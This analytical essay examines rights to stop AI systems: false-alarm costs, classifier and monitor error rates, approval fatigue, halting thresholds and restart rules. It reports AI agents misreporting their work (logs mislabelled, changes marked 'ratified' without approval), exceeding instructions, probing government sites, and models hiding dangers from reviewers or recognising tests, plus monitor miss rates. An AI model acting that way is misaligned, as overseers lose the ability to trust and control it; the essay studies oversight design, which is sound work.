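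People are also likely to hold back because they are committed to a plan. Many people's work for the year will depend on a large training run, so waiting for the next checkpoint will nearly always seem reasonable. Unlike a pilot on a bad landing approach, an engineer monitoring the run usually doesn't share the danger with the people a failure would harm, and may own shares that would lose value if the launch were delayed.

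The effect of deference is harder to predict. AI researchers believe they argue with their bosses more freely than nurses argue with consultants, and engineers can often reach the controls themselves. But they are also likely to be unsure when to act, which the nurses mostly weren't. Nurses could check a blood pressure reading against a set limit, but there is no agreed list of warning signs for a model in training. Hospital staff called for help for only 30% of patients even when the criteria were written on the ward wall, so it would be optimistic to expect more from people who have to work out the criteria as they go.

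An AI company could copy the most useful part of Martha's Rule fairly cheaply by letting any employee, on any team, call a small group that didn't build the model and ask it to look at a run within the hour. The employee wouldn't have to allege that anyone had broken a rule. OpenAI's dissent reports are similar in spirit, but they don't include an engineer on another team who gets worried at two in the morning.

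## What does a false alarm cost?

A needless stop can do harm, so people sometimes have good reason to hesitate before stopping something. For AI systems, the harm depends mostly on what someone halts and for how long. A false alarm can also do harm later if people start ignoring alarms or engineers make the system slower to stop.

### Pausing a training run

Large training runs already stop often. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of training, or about one every three hours. Of these, 419 were unexpected, and most of those came from confirmed or suspected hardware faults. The run used 16,384 Nvidia H100 processors, and with that many chips working on one job, failures are frequent. Meta still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training.

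*MoFa* (2025) explains that a checkpoint saves the model's weights, the state of the algorithm that adjusts them, and the seeds for generating random numbers, so an interrupted training run can continue from where it was. Engineers use the same procedure to resume a run after a hardware fault or a deliberate interruption.

*Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024), which describes the Chinese company DeepSeek's computing system, reports that its software typically saved a checkpoint every five minutes, so a sudden failure lost no more than five minutes of work. A planned pause can lose almost nothing if engineers save a checkpoint first.

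Restarting takes longer because the processors have to reconnect with one another and then load the saved state. Reconnecting 2,048 processors can take 1,000 seconds (about 17 minutes), according to *FFTrainer* (2025).

Companies have become better at this since Meta's run. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, kept 9,600 processors doing useful training for 97% of a three-month period. It also counts 38,236 obvious failures in that period, but these must come from more than this one job, which would otherwise have failed every three and a half minutes.

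A rough sum shows what a short false alarm costs. Suppose each processor rents for $3 an hour, a round figure close to what some cloud companies have charged for an H100. A false alarm pauses a run the size of Meta's for half an hour, five minutes of progress are lost, and restarting takes 17 minutes. The processors therefore do nothing useful for 52 minutes:

16,384 processors × $3 × 52/60 hours ≈ $43,000

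One such alarm every week would waste about 0.5% of the run's time, much less than Meta lost to ordinary faults and maintenance, though longer pauses would waste more.

| Time lost | 16,384 processors | 100,000 processors |
|---|---|---|
| 52 minutes | $43,000 | $260,000 |
| One day | $1.2 million | $7.2 million |
| Two weeks | $16.5 million | $101 million |

These figures are proportional to the price, and newer chips cost more. They also depend on the processors sitting idle, though a company with several projects could give them other work. But the figures leave out staff time and the effect of releasing a model later, and the delay is probably the greater worry for a company in a race. A two-week halt might change a release date, though a half-hour halt won't.

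Reinforcement learning is a little harder to pause without losing work. Agents may be halfway through thousands of practice tasks, and a checkpoint of the model doesn't necessarily save the state of each one. The company can usually rerun those tasks.

### Interrupting an agent

A false alarm is least disruptive when it blocks a single action. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an agent blocked in that mode is told why and usually finds another way to do the task, so a mistake means one retry. Stopping the whole session is more disruptive. If the furniture wholesaler's sales manager had stopped her agent by mistake, somebody would have had to work out which customers still needed an email.

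A false alarm can do much more harm when other work depends on the agent. Gene Kim, who writes about running software reliably, had built a personal system of long-running agents with the help of Fable 5. They handled his calendar and messages and maintained about 50 collections of code. According to the technology publisher O'Reilly, two of his main agents switched to the weaker Opus 4.8 mid-conversation when Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 on 12 June. Kim turned off the agents' scheduled jobs, but one ran anyway at 3 a.m.

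Most of the failures were hard to see. One agent labelled its log entries "Fable" all day although Opus was producing them. A change marked "ratified" went into the main copy of the code, though nobody had ratified it. Kim, a specialist in this kind of emergency, needed about three hours to get the system under control.

Much of the trouble came from agents that carried on with a different model. Fable had worked around an outdated help message by checking the underlying code, but Opus read that a command didn't exist and gave up. For a simple chatbot, switching automatically to a weaker model is probably an easy way to make a halt less disruptive. For a system like Kim's, a clean stop might have been easier to repair.

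Kim had also heard the day before that he would lose access to Fable in ten days, and he had started preparing instructions that a weaker model could follow. More notice would probably have saved him most of the trouble. Companies can give notice before a planned withdrawal, but rarely before an emergency halt.

### Nineteen days without Fable

Nobody seems to have published the total cost of the June suspension to Anthropic or its customers. Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its share sale that similar government actions could happen again and cause "significant reputational harm", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

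One outside estimate put the commercial damage fairly low. *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026), by the forecasting company FutureSearch, still forecast that Anthropic would be earning at a rate of about $93 billion a year by May 2027, the same as before the order. But FutureSearch lowered its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would go public by late May 2027 from 88% to 78%, and cut its pessimistic estimate of the company's value after going public from $750 billion to $627 billion. It reversed more than half of that cut in valuation once the government lifted the order. Anthropic went public in November.

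These are one forecaster's judgments, and they concern the company more than its customers. Anthropic's older models stayed available, so most customers could use those instead. Fable had also been on sale for only three days, so few businesses had come to depend on it as heavily as Kim did. Withdrawing a model that thousands of companies had used for a year would probably cost far more.

*100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reports that about 100 cybersecurity leaders asked the government to reverse the order. They argued that it disarmed defenders while the Chinese company Zhipu AI filled the gap with its own model. The harm to defenders is plausible but hard to measure, because nobody knows which security flaws Fable would have found in those weeks. *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026) adds that businesses in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region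 had no recourse for the 19 days they were locked out.

Some of the harm continued after the suspension ended. To get the order lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported jailbreak in more than 99% of cases. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Fable's filters already blocked many probably harmless requests as a deliberate safety margin. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, so the customer usually gets a weaker answer instead of none.

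The two sides still dispute whether the suspension was a false alarm. After the suspension, Anthropic disclosed that Fable had also written code to exploit one of the flaws it found, which the company had not mentioned in its first statement. But it said every model it tested could do the same, including the much smaller Haiku 4.5. If so, officials withdrew Fable over something customers could do with models still on sale.

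But Anthropic ran those tests itself, and the government has not published its evidence. The jailbreak was real, and Anthropic fixed it, so the alarm was at least partly justified.

Anthropic has proposed making such disputes easier to settle by scoring each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little skill an attacker needs, and how easily other people could discover it. Fable's jailbreak would presumably score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right. A shared scale would help most if someone other than the developer did the scoring.

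### Do people stop listening?

After several false alarms, people may respond less to the next alarm, even if it is genuine. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. In experiments by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), about nine in ten participants roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were genuine. If three-quarters were genuine, they answered about three-quarters. People who do this when they can't tell which alarms are genuine will miss some of the genuine ones.

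Wickens and Dixon (2007) combined results from 20 studies of people using imperfect warning systems and estimated that people did worse with a system than without it when it was right less than about 70% of the time. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* puts the threshold at about 75% and adds that people may keep relying on a system below that point, even though they would do better to ignore it. Other people make the opposite mistake and disregard good alarms. The exact threshold is a weak guide outside the laboratory, where the tasks and the consequences of mistakes are different.

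Tornado warnings provide evidence from real emergencies, and about 75% of those issued in the US in 2008 were false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared areas with different shares of false warnings, using tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. It found more deaths and injuries where false alarms were more common, after allowing for other differences. Where the share of false warnings was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between areas), there were 12% to 29% more deaths. The paper concluded that the weather service couldn't reduce casualties simply by accepting more false alarms to miss fewer tornadoes.

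Later work casts some doubt on the explanation. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States. The share of false alarms in a person's county did not predict whether they would take shelter, and people thought warnings were more accurate than they were. Other survey evidence is mixed. In one analysis, a county's actual share of false alarms predicted how people responded to warnings, but did not predict how many false alarms they thought they had experienced.

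It is hard to see how people could lose trust because of a false-alarm rate they haven't noticed. Perhaps they respond to their experience without being able to put a number on it, or places with many false alarms differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier. Casualty figures reflect what people did, but not why. Surveys can record people's reasons, but someone who says she would go to the basement may not do so.

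An experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) suggests that reducing false alarms slightly may not help much. Participants decided whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a system that sometimes predicted ice that never formed. They made worse decisions when the false-alarm rate was very high or very low, and lowering it slightly made no significant difference. Showing them the probability of freezing helped more, presumably because they could see that a warning might be reasonable even if the roads stayed clear.

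### The car that waited a second

Engineers sometimes reduce false alarms by making the machine wait before it acts. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash.

| Time before impact | What happened |
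|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The car's sensors first detected her |
| 5.2 to 1.5 seconds | The software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded the record of her movement each time |
| 1.2 seconds | The software identified a collision risk that called for emergency action, and a one-second delay began |
| 0.2 seconds | The delay ended, an alert sounded, and the car began to slow gently |
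| Impact | The car was travelling at about 39 mph |

Uber called the one-second delay "action suppression". The company worried that its experimental software would detect dangers that didn't exist and make the car brake or swerve violently, which could cause a crash. During the delay, the computer checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the human operator could take over. But the car made no sound to alert the operator that the delay had begun.

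If hard braking could no longer prevent the collision by the time the delay ended, the car only sounded the alert and slowed gently. Whenever Uber's own system was driving, Uber also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo, the car's manufacturer, had built in.

The board said the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks and supervising operators inadequately, and found that restricting emergency braking had made testing on public roads more dangerous. The delay was only one of several causes. By a rough calculation, braking hard 1.2 seconds before impact would probably not have kept the car from hitting Herzberg, but it might have halved the car's speed when it hit her.

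Uber removed the delay after the crash. Its worry about false alarms was reasonable, since a car that brakes hard for no reason can be hit from behind. But a delay that screens out false alarms also makes the car respond later to real danger, and the operator who was supposed to make up for this didn't know she was needed.

### Checking twice before blocking

Anthropic's auto mode also uses a second check to reduce false alarms. A fast filter first checks each action of a risky type and leans towards blocking it. If the filter flags the action, the classifier reasons more carefully about whether to let it through. Anthropic tested both steps on real actions by its employees' agents, on real cases where an agent had gone beyond its instructions, and on artificial attempts to steal data.

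| | First check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, out of 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data thefts missed, out of 1,000 artificial cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second check removed about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubled the misses. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some code may not want it to overwrite the project's history. The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could be quite different.

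This delay is much safer than Uber's because the action doesn't run until the classifier has checked it, while Uber's car kept moving during the delay. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is more like Uber's delay if the suspicious agent keeps its internet access in the meantime.

Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, most alarms can be false, because dangerous actions are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Of 100,000 actions, 100 are dangerous, and the classifier blocks 83 of them. It also blocks about 400 of the 99,900 harmless ones. More than four in five blocks are then false alarms, a higher share than for the tornado warnings.

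That would be a serious problem if a person had to investigate all 483. In auto mode, most blocks go back to the agent, and the user hears about them only if they keep happening. Each false alarm therefore causes little disruption, and the user has less reason to ignore the classifier.

### Approving everything

Most of Claude Code's permission prompts concern harmless actions, so they resemble an alarm that is nearly always false. Users approved 93% of them when Anthropic first described auto mode and 97% by August 2026. These rates are consistent with approval fatigue, in which people who face too many requests stop reading them properly, but they don't prove carelessness, since most of the actions deserved approval.

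Many users also found ways to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules let the agent run almost anything. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands to the computer's operating system.

Anthropic then tested whether people notice a dangerous request. A research firm paid 1,053 testers to work with the agent, and partway through each session it replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

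The decline looks like approval fatigue, though testers who had already seen 50 prompts may have differed from the rest in other ways. Testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose files were at risk. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make auto mode the default.

But fatigue can explain only part of the failure. Even early in a session, testers approved about five of every six dangerous commands. Some may not have understood what the command would do, and others may never have read it. Asking for approval less often might help people stay alert, but it wouldn't help someone who can't recognise a dangerous command.

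## How easy should stopping be, and how hard should restarting be?

Any rule that lets people stop dangerous systems will also let them stop some harmless ones. The number of needless halts worth accepting depends on what they cost and how much harm the justified halts prevent. Nobody has good figures for AI, so the dollar amounts in these examples are mostly invented, but the arithmetic shows which facts matter most.

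### How likely must danger be?

Call the probability of danger p. A needless halt costs F. A justified halt saves M, which is the harm it prevents minus the cost of halting. On average, a halt does more good than harm when

p × M > (1 − p) × F

or, rearranged,

p > F / (F + M)

Suppose a needless halt costs $2 million and a justified one saves $200 million. Halting is then worthwhile if the probability that it is justified is above 2/202, or about 1%. Only the ratio of the two amounts matters, so the threshold would be the same if a needless halt cost $20 and a justified one saved $2,000.

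Now suppose 1 case in 1,000 is dangerous, and a monitor detects 95% of dangerous cases but also goes off in 2% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 cases, 100 are dangerous, and the monitor catches 95 of them. It also goes off in 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless cases. When the monitor goes off, the chance of danger is therefore about 4.5% (95 out of 2,093), well over the threshold.

Halting is right even though about 95 of every 100 alarms are false, because over all 100,000 cases the needless halts cost about $4 billion and the justified ones save $19 billion. An engineer who has halted three harmless systems in a row hasn't necessarily shown bad judgment, since three alarms in a row will all be false about 87% of the time.

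This conclusion depends heavily on how often danger is present. If danger were present in fewer than about 1 case in 4,750, the same alarm would no longer justify a halt. Nobody knows the rate for AI systems, and it probably differs a great deal between an agent that sorts email and one in a hacking test.

The threshold also rises with the length of the halt. The earlier cost estimates for a training run the size of Meta's give these thresholds if a justified halt still saves $200 million:

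| Length of halt | Cost if needless | Chance of danger needed |
|---|---|---|
| 52 minutes | $43,000 | 0.02% |
| One day | $1.2 million | 0.6% |
| Two weeks | $16.5 million | 7.6% |

An alarm that means a 4.5% chance of danger therefore justifies stopping for a day, but not for two weeks unless someone finds further evidence. A short pause saves $200 million only if people use it to find the danger, and without an alarm they would hardly know where to look. So the top row doesn't justify pausing every run, although taken literally it would, since 1 case in 1,000 is dangerous even without an alarm.

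A company may also set its threshold too high because other people would suffer much of the harm. If it would bear only $20 million of the $200 million, its threshold is about 9%, and even a careful company would ignore some alarms that society would want it to act on.

The rule gives little guidance about catastrophes. If a halt might prevent $2 trillion of harm, the threshold falls to one in a million, and nobody can estimate such a small probability with any confidence. People who oppose the halt can also name a catastrophe it might lead to, such as an authoritarian state getting the technology first. The answer then depends almost entirely on which catastrophe someone finds more plausible. The rule is more useful for incidents that happen often enough for a company to keep records.

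### When is it better to check first?

Responders can also investigate an alarm before halting, and halt only if they can't show that it is false. The check costs c, mostly in staff time. It clears a share r of the false alarms, so the company avoids those needless halts. But if the danger is real, the system keeps running during the check and does extra harm, D. Checking first is better when

c + p × D < (1 − p) × r × F

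Suppose the check costs almost nothing and clears 90% of false alarms. With a 4.5% chance of danger, the right-hand side is about $1.7 million, so checking first is better if the delay would add less than about $38 million of harm. For a half-hour check, that is nearly $1.3 million a minute. An agent misfiling invoices does far less damage than that, but one spreading through a hospital's computers could do more.

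This calculation assumes that the check never clears a real danger. But on 27 June, OpenAI's responders found an innocent-looking explanation for an alarm and let a hacking test continue. If the check wrongly clears one real danger in ten, and each mistake loses the full $200 million, the limit on extra harm falls from $38 million to about $20 million. If it wrongly clears nearly one in five, checking first is never worthwhile. In Anthropic's tests of auto mode, the second check let through about one in nine of the dangerous actions that the first caught, though the sample was small.

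A stricter standard of proof should make such mistakes rarer, but it will also clear fewer false alarms. A check that clears only half of the false alarms but makes no mistakes is worthwhile if the delay adds less than $21 million of harm. OpenAI's rule that responders must "conclusively" establish a false alarm probably involves the same trade-off, since a plausible explanation isn't enough.

The company can also make the delay less dangerous by cutting the agent's internet access when the alarm sounds. The agent can then do less harm during the half-hour, so responders can reasonably check more alarms before halting anything.

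Checking also makes the remaining alarms more likely to be real. In the original example, a check that clears 90% of the 1,998 false alarms leaves about 200, along with all 95 real ones. Responders who halt the system in one of these remaining cases will be right about 32% of the time.

### One person or two?

So far, a monitor or a single decision has triggered the halt. Suppose instead that ten people hold stop authority and each examines the case independently. Each has a 1% chance of wanting to stop a harmless system and a 30% chance of spotting a real danger. The gains below are measured relative to never halting, assuming a needless halt costs $2 million and a justified one saves $200 million.

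| Who can order a halt | Harmless cases halted | Dangerous cases halted | Average gain per case if 0.1% are dangerous | Average gain per case if 4.5% are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One named person | 1% | 30% | $40,000 | $2.7 million |
| Any one of ten | 9.6% | 97% | $3,000 | $8.6 million |
| Any two of ten | 0.4% | 85% | $162,000 | $7.7 million |
| Any three of ten | 0.01% | 62% | $123,000 | $5.6 million |

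In routine cases, requiring two people to stop the system works much better, because needless halts cancel nearly all the benefit of letting one person stop it. After an alarm, when the chance of danger is 4.5%, letting any one person stop it is better. The two rules are equally good when the chance is about 0.75%. A company could therefore require two people in routine cases and only one after an alarm.

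When someone wants to stop a system, her colleagues' silence is evidence against danger only if they have examined the case. If nine colleagues have looked at the same evidence and seen nothing wrong, her objection raises the chance of danger only from 0.1% to 0.13%. If exactly one of the nine agrees with her, the chance rises to 5.3%. If nobody else has looked, her judgment alone raises it to 2.9%, which is above the 1% threshold.

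An engineer working alone at night should therefore be able to stop a system by herself, while a panel of ten whose members have all read the same file can reasonably wait for a second objection. On a panel of three, one objection against two approvals still means a 1.5% chance of danger. That favours letting a single member veto, as OpenAI does with the senior reviewers of its training runs.

Sah and Stiglitz (1986) studied the same trade-off in business in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*. They compared organisations in which either of two people can accept a project with organisations in which both must accept it. The first kind accepts more good projects and more bad ones. If each person independently accepts a given project with probability q, the chance that at least one accepts it is 1 − (1 − q)², while the chance that both do is q².

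Either halting or continuing can be treated as the action that needs support. If any one person can halt a run, everyone must in effect agree to continue it. A rule that makes it easy to stop therefore makes it equally hard to continue, so people who disagree about stop rights are often disagreeing about which of the two should need more support.

Sah and Stiglitz showed in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) that a larger committee should require more votes, but that the number of votes should grow more slowly than the committee. If 100 people could each stop a run alone, they would halt 63% of harmless cases. If stopping it required any five of them to agree, they would halt only 0.3% of harmless cases and miss almost no real dangers. These figures assume that all 100 people judge independently, which seldom happens in one company.

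### The unilateralist's curse

The trouble with letting one person stop a system is an example of the unilateralist's curse, which Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Suppose several people who want what is best for everyone can each take some action alone, and each makes an imperfect estimate of its value. The person with the highest estimate is the most likely to act, so the group takes too many harmful actions even though nobody in it is biased or selfish.

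In their model, people's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. An action with a true value of −1 has about a 16% chance of looking worthwhile to any one person, and about a 50% chance of looking worthwhile to at least one person in a group of four.

The same thing happens when anyone can block an action. If anyone in a company can stop a run, the most pessimistic person decides whether it continues. Bostrom and his co-authors cite a Norse myth in which the dead god Baldr could return if everything in the world wept for him. Everything did except one giantess, so he stayed in the underworld.

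They suggest that people share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. If that isn't possible, each person should consider what it would mean if she were the only one who wanted to act, like the engineer with nine silent colleagues. On their assumptions, a member of a group of four should act only if her estimate of the action's value is at least one standard deviation above zero. People can also agree to follow a vote or an existing law, even if they privately disagree with it.

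The curse applies to AI companies that go ahead as well as to employees who stop them. If six companies could each release a dangerous kind of model, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, there is a 47% chance that at least one of them releases it. Giving people inside each company the right to stop a release makes that less likely. Someone worried about the curse could therefore consistently support both a two-person rule for stopping and a government power to block releases.

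Bostrom and colleagues concede that many people in history who acted alone turned out to be right. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among the officials who had access to them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue against the theory. Bostrom and his co-authors answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that other pressures may have held people back too much, in which case the curse helped by bringing the number of independent actions closer to the right level.

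That answer matters for stop rights because evidence from cockpits and hospital wards suggests that people who are allowed to stop usually hold back. Suppose each of the ten people acts on only a third of the occasions when she thinks she should. A rule that lets any one of them stop then catches 65% of real dangers and halts about 3% of harmless cases, while a two-person rule catches only 26% of the dangers. Even when just 1 case in 1,000 is dangerous, the one-person rule now does better, with an average gain of about $65,000 per case compared with $52,000 for the two-person rule. Requiring two people may also increase hesitation, since the first person has to find and persuade a second.

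Shared mistakes also change the result. If all ten people always reach the same conclusion, every rule performs as one person would, with 1% false halts and 30% detection. More realistically, a fifth of dangers might be invisible to everyone, perhaps because the model hides them. If each person still spots 30% of all dangers on average, one-person stopping catches 79% of them and two-person stopping catches 75%. Requiring a second person lowers detection by only four percentage points, but neither rule can catch the hidden fifth. The company would gain more from a reviewer with different information, such as an outside tester, than from an eleventh engineer with the same information as the first ten.

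### Should restarting be harder than stopping?

An asymmetric stop right makes restarting an AI system harder than stopping it. One argument for it is that a restart can usually wait for better evidence, whereas a halt often can't. Another is the unilateralist's curse, which is that a mistaken action becomes more likely as more people are able to take it alone. If any of ten people could restart a dangerous system, and each had an independent 20% chance of wrongly thinking it safe, there would be an 89% chance that at least one would think so. Requiring two named people to approve the restart would reduce the chance of a wrong approval to 4%. Letting anyone stop and anyone restart would also invite what Bostrom and colleagues call a "tug-o-war", in which people keep undoing one another's decisions.

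The best argument against making it harder to restart than to stop is that a difficult restart makes each halt more expensive. If every halt of a run the size of Meta's led to a two-week review, even a needless halt would cost $16.5 million. People would then have good reason to hesitate over small doubts, and they would be right to ignore an alarm that meant a 4.5% chance of danger. Toyota's workers pull the cord so readily partly because the line can start again as soon as the problem is solved.

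Requiring more approvals also delays safe restarts. If each reviewer independently wrongly rejects 10% of safe systems, requiring two approvals holds up 19% of them, and requiring ten holds up 65%. A few well-informed approvers therefore seem better than a large committee.

#### The emergency stop

Factories have long made machines easy to stop and harder to restart. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), an international standard also known as ISO 13850, requires that a single human action be enough to trigger an emergency stop. After that, no start command may work until someone deliberately releases the stop button. Releasing the button must not restart the machine, so someone has to start it separately.

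*ISO13850*, a guide from the switch maker IDEC, adds that the machine's instructions must tell users to look for why the machine stopped before they release the button. Where several people enter a dangerous area, the guide suggests a switch that each worker can lock with her own padlock. One person can then stop the machine, but it can't restart until every worker has removed her padlock.

Software often breaks the rule that starting again should take a separate action. A server that automatically relaunches a program after an administrator kills it is like a machine that restarts when someone releases the stop button. A company could keep two records for each system, one showing whether a halt is in force and the other whether someone has authorised the system to run. Lifting the halt would change only the first record.

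The standard also requires that people be able to press the button without first considering the consequences. This is much harder to achieve for AI, because a sudden stop may leave payments half finished unless the designers have planned for it. Designers should also prevent accidental presses without slowing down deliberate ones, and the standard recommends positioning the button to avoid accidents rather than covering it. For an agent, that might mean a separate stop control placed where users are unlikely to click it by mistake, rather than several confirmation screens.

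Under ISO's standard for emergency stops on machinery, a stop is an addition to other safeguards, never a substitute. The standard doesn't apply to machines whose risk a stop would not reduce. An AI agent that has already copied itself to another company's servers is probably in that category, because stopping the original would leave the copy running.

#### Launch holds

Rocket launches show how to set a restart rule in advance. Under NASA's *Launch Commit Criteria and Background* for the Space Shuttle, three consoles had hold switches, and spoken requests for a hold went to the test director, who managed the countdown clock. Software could also hold the count if a measurement went out of range. After someone pressed a switch, the count stopped at the next of seven fixed points, much as a car on Toyota's line stops at a fixed point. In the last 31 seconds the count could no longer be held,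 so pressing a switch ended the launch attempt.

Going ahead with a launch requires more agreement than stopping it. NASA's *Launch Services Program Pre-Launch Readiness Reviews* (2005), a directive for launches NASA buys from commercial companies, requires a "Go" from everyone polled about five minutes before launch. Once the final countdown has started, nobody can waive a mandatory launch condition. This rule protects the team from talking itself into an exception when everyone wants to launch and there is little time to think.

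In the 2026 Artemis II countdown, restarting became harder as launch approached, according to Local 10's *NASA Artemis II* (2026). At six minutes before launch, the team could hold for nearly the whole launch window and then continue. Between six minutes and 90 seconds, it could hold for up to three minutes, but a longer hold sent the count back to ten minutes. In the last 90 seconds, any hold sent it back to ten minutes. Everyone knew these conditions before the countdown began, so nobody had to negotiate them during a hold.

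NASA also built a 30-minute hold into the Artemis II countdown, which gave the team time to catch up without anyone having to ask for it. AI companies could similarly schedule a pause before each large step in a training run.

A launch is more like releasing a model than running an agent, because a rocket on the pad is relatively safe while people decide. When an agent is already causing harm, there is no time for a poll. But the Artemis rule, which bases the requirements for restarting on when the halt came and how long it lasted, would suit AI training well. One person's approval could be enough to end a brief pause over a false alarm, while a training run in which the model had broken into another company's systems would need much more than that to resume.

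#### How much evidence should a restart need?

If keeping a system off would cost another $2 million, restarting makes sense once the chance of danger is below the same 1%. If the chance is 4.5% after an alarm, getting it below 1% doesn't require very strong evidence. Passing a test would be enough if harmless systems always pass it and dangerous ones pass no more than about a fifth of the time.

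If an alarm survives a check, the chance of danger rises to 32%, so the restart test must give a dangerous system no more than about a 1 in 48 chance of passing. A test that strict may be hard to build for a model that can recognise when someone is testing it. This difference is a good reason not to apply one restart rule to every halt. Responders who find a broken sensor can restart the system at once, while those who still can't explain the alarm should need much stronger evidence and a second approver.

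### Misuse, rivals and endless halts

People could abuse a right to stop runs easily. An employee might delay a project she dislikes, or a thief might use her stolen password to disrupt the company. Needlessly pausing a run for 52 minutes every day would waste about 3.6% of its time. That would be irritating but tolerable, and the company would soon notice who was doing it.

A person who could shut down a model for every customer could do much more damage than one who could only pause a single session, so what one person can stop alone should be limited. ISO 13850 allows a button to cover one section of a machine if stopping everything would create new dangers or needlessly affect production. It then requires that people be able to see what each button stops. With an AI model, a user could pause her own session and an engineer could pause her own team's run, but withdrawing the model worldwide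 would take more than one person. The company can revoke the right to stop a system from someone who abuses it, but if it also revokes the right for honest mistakes, people will be reluctant to use it.

Rivalry is a harder objection. In the week that OpenAI paused training in September 2026, President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). On this view, a halt helps a competitor and may not even prevent the harm.

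The halting rule can account for this. If a rival would cause nine-tenths of the same harm anyway, a halt saves $20 million instead of $200 million, and the threshold rises from 1% to about 9%. This is a real argument against a long pause meant to keep a dangerous ability out of the world. It is a weak argument when an agent is breaking into a hospital's computers, because a rival's progress doesn't make that break-in inevitable. Short halts also give rivals very little advantage.

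For longer pauses, the obvious remedy is for companies to stop together. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* reports that 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, including Dario Amodei, asked the US government in July 2026 to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Their letter suggests that many people at these companies would accept limits that also applied to competitors. Those limits still wouldn't bind companies in countries that refuse to join.

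A halt can also last too long because nobody wants to end it. Whoever approves a restart will get the blame if it goes wrong, while few people will notice the benefits lost by waiting another week. Vague conditions for restarting make this worse. Condon quotes OpenAI as promising to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Outsiders couldn't tell from that promise when the company ought to restart, or whether it had restarted too soon.

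An expiry date would help, but it could also let a dangerous system restart automatically because a reviewer was away. The emergency stop suggests a way to avoid this. Once a halt expired, a restart would be allowed, but the system would stay off until an authorised person chose to start it. Under the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, the order would stay in force if officials did nothing.

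A halt that expires works best with a prompt review by people who didn't order it. For example, any engineer might be able to pause a large training run for an hour, and two people might be able to extend the pause to a day. After that, a small group would have to give written reasons for continuing the pause and state what evidence would end it. If the group missed its deadline, the decision would pass to someone more senior. The engineer who first objected should get an answer to her concerns but not a permanent veto, because a single mistake could then end the project.

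These time limits are guesses based on the losses in the examples. A company with much larger runs might choose shorter limits, and a hospital that depends on an AI system might need a replacement ready before anyone could stop the system for a day. In both cases, people could still act on weak evidence at first but would need stronger evidence as the losses from the halt grew.

### Should monitors be able to stop a system themselves?

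Automated monitors could avoid both hesitation and the delay of waking someone up. In a letter dated 31 August, OpenAI told two House Democrats that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). OpenAI had already described fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems as its end goal.

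The July break-in is a good argument for this. OpenAI's systems had raised alarms beforehand, but the decision to stop depended on people who didn't yet understand what they were seeing. Casar, one of the letter's recipients, pointed out in his reply that none of the roughly 1,200 agents involved had alerted a human (Casar, 2026).

Whether a machine should make that decision depends partly on how fast harm could grow. In the earlier example, halting at once is better than checking first if the delay would add more than $38 million of harm. An agent that can spread through a network in minutes might cause that much harm before an engineer can check the alarm. For slower problems, people can rule out most false alarms before halting anything.

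It also depends on how often the monitor is wrong. The monitor in the example would trigger 1,998 needless halts in 100,000 cases, which is too many if each one stops a whole training run. Some signals are much more reliable. OpenAI is adding "deception-based tripwires" to its research systems. A typical tripwire is a decoy, such as a fake password that no legitimate task has reason to use. Suppose a decoy catches only half of real dangers but goes off in 1 of 10,000 harmless cases. If 1 case in 1,000 is dangerous, there is an 83% chance of real danger when the decoy goes off. An automatic halt is much easier to defend on that evidence than on a vague suspicion about an agent's reasoning.

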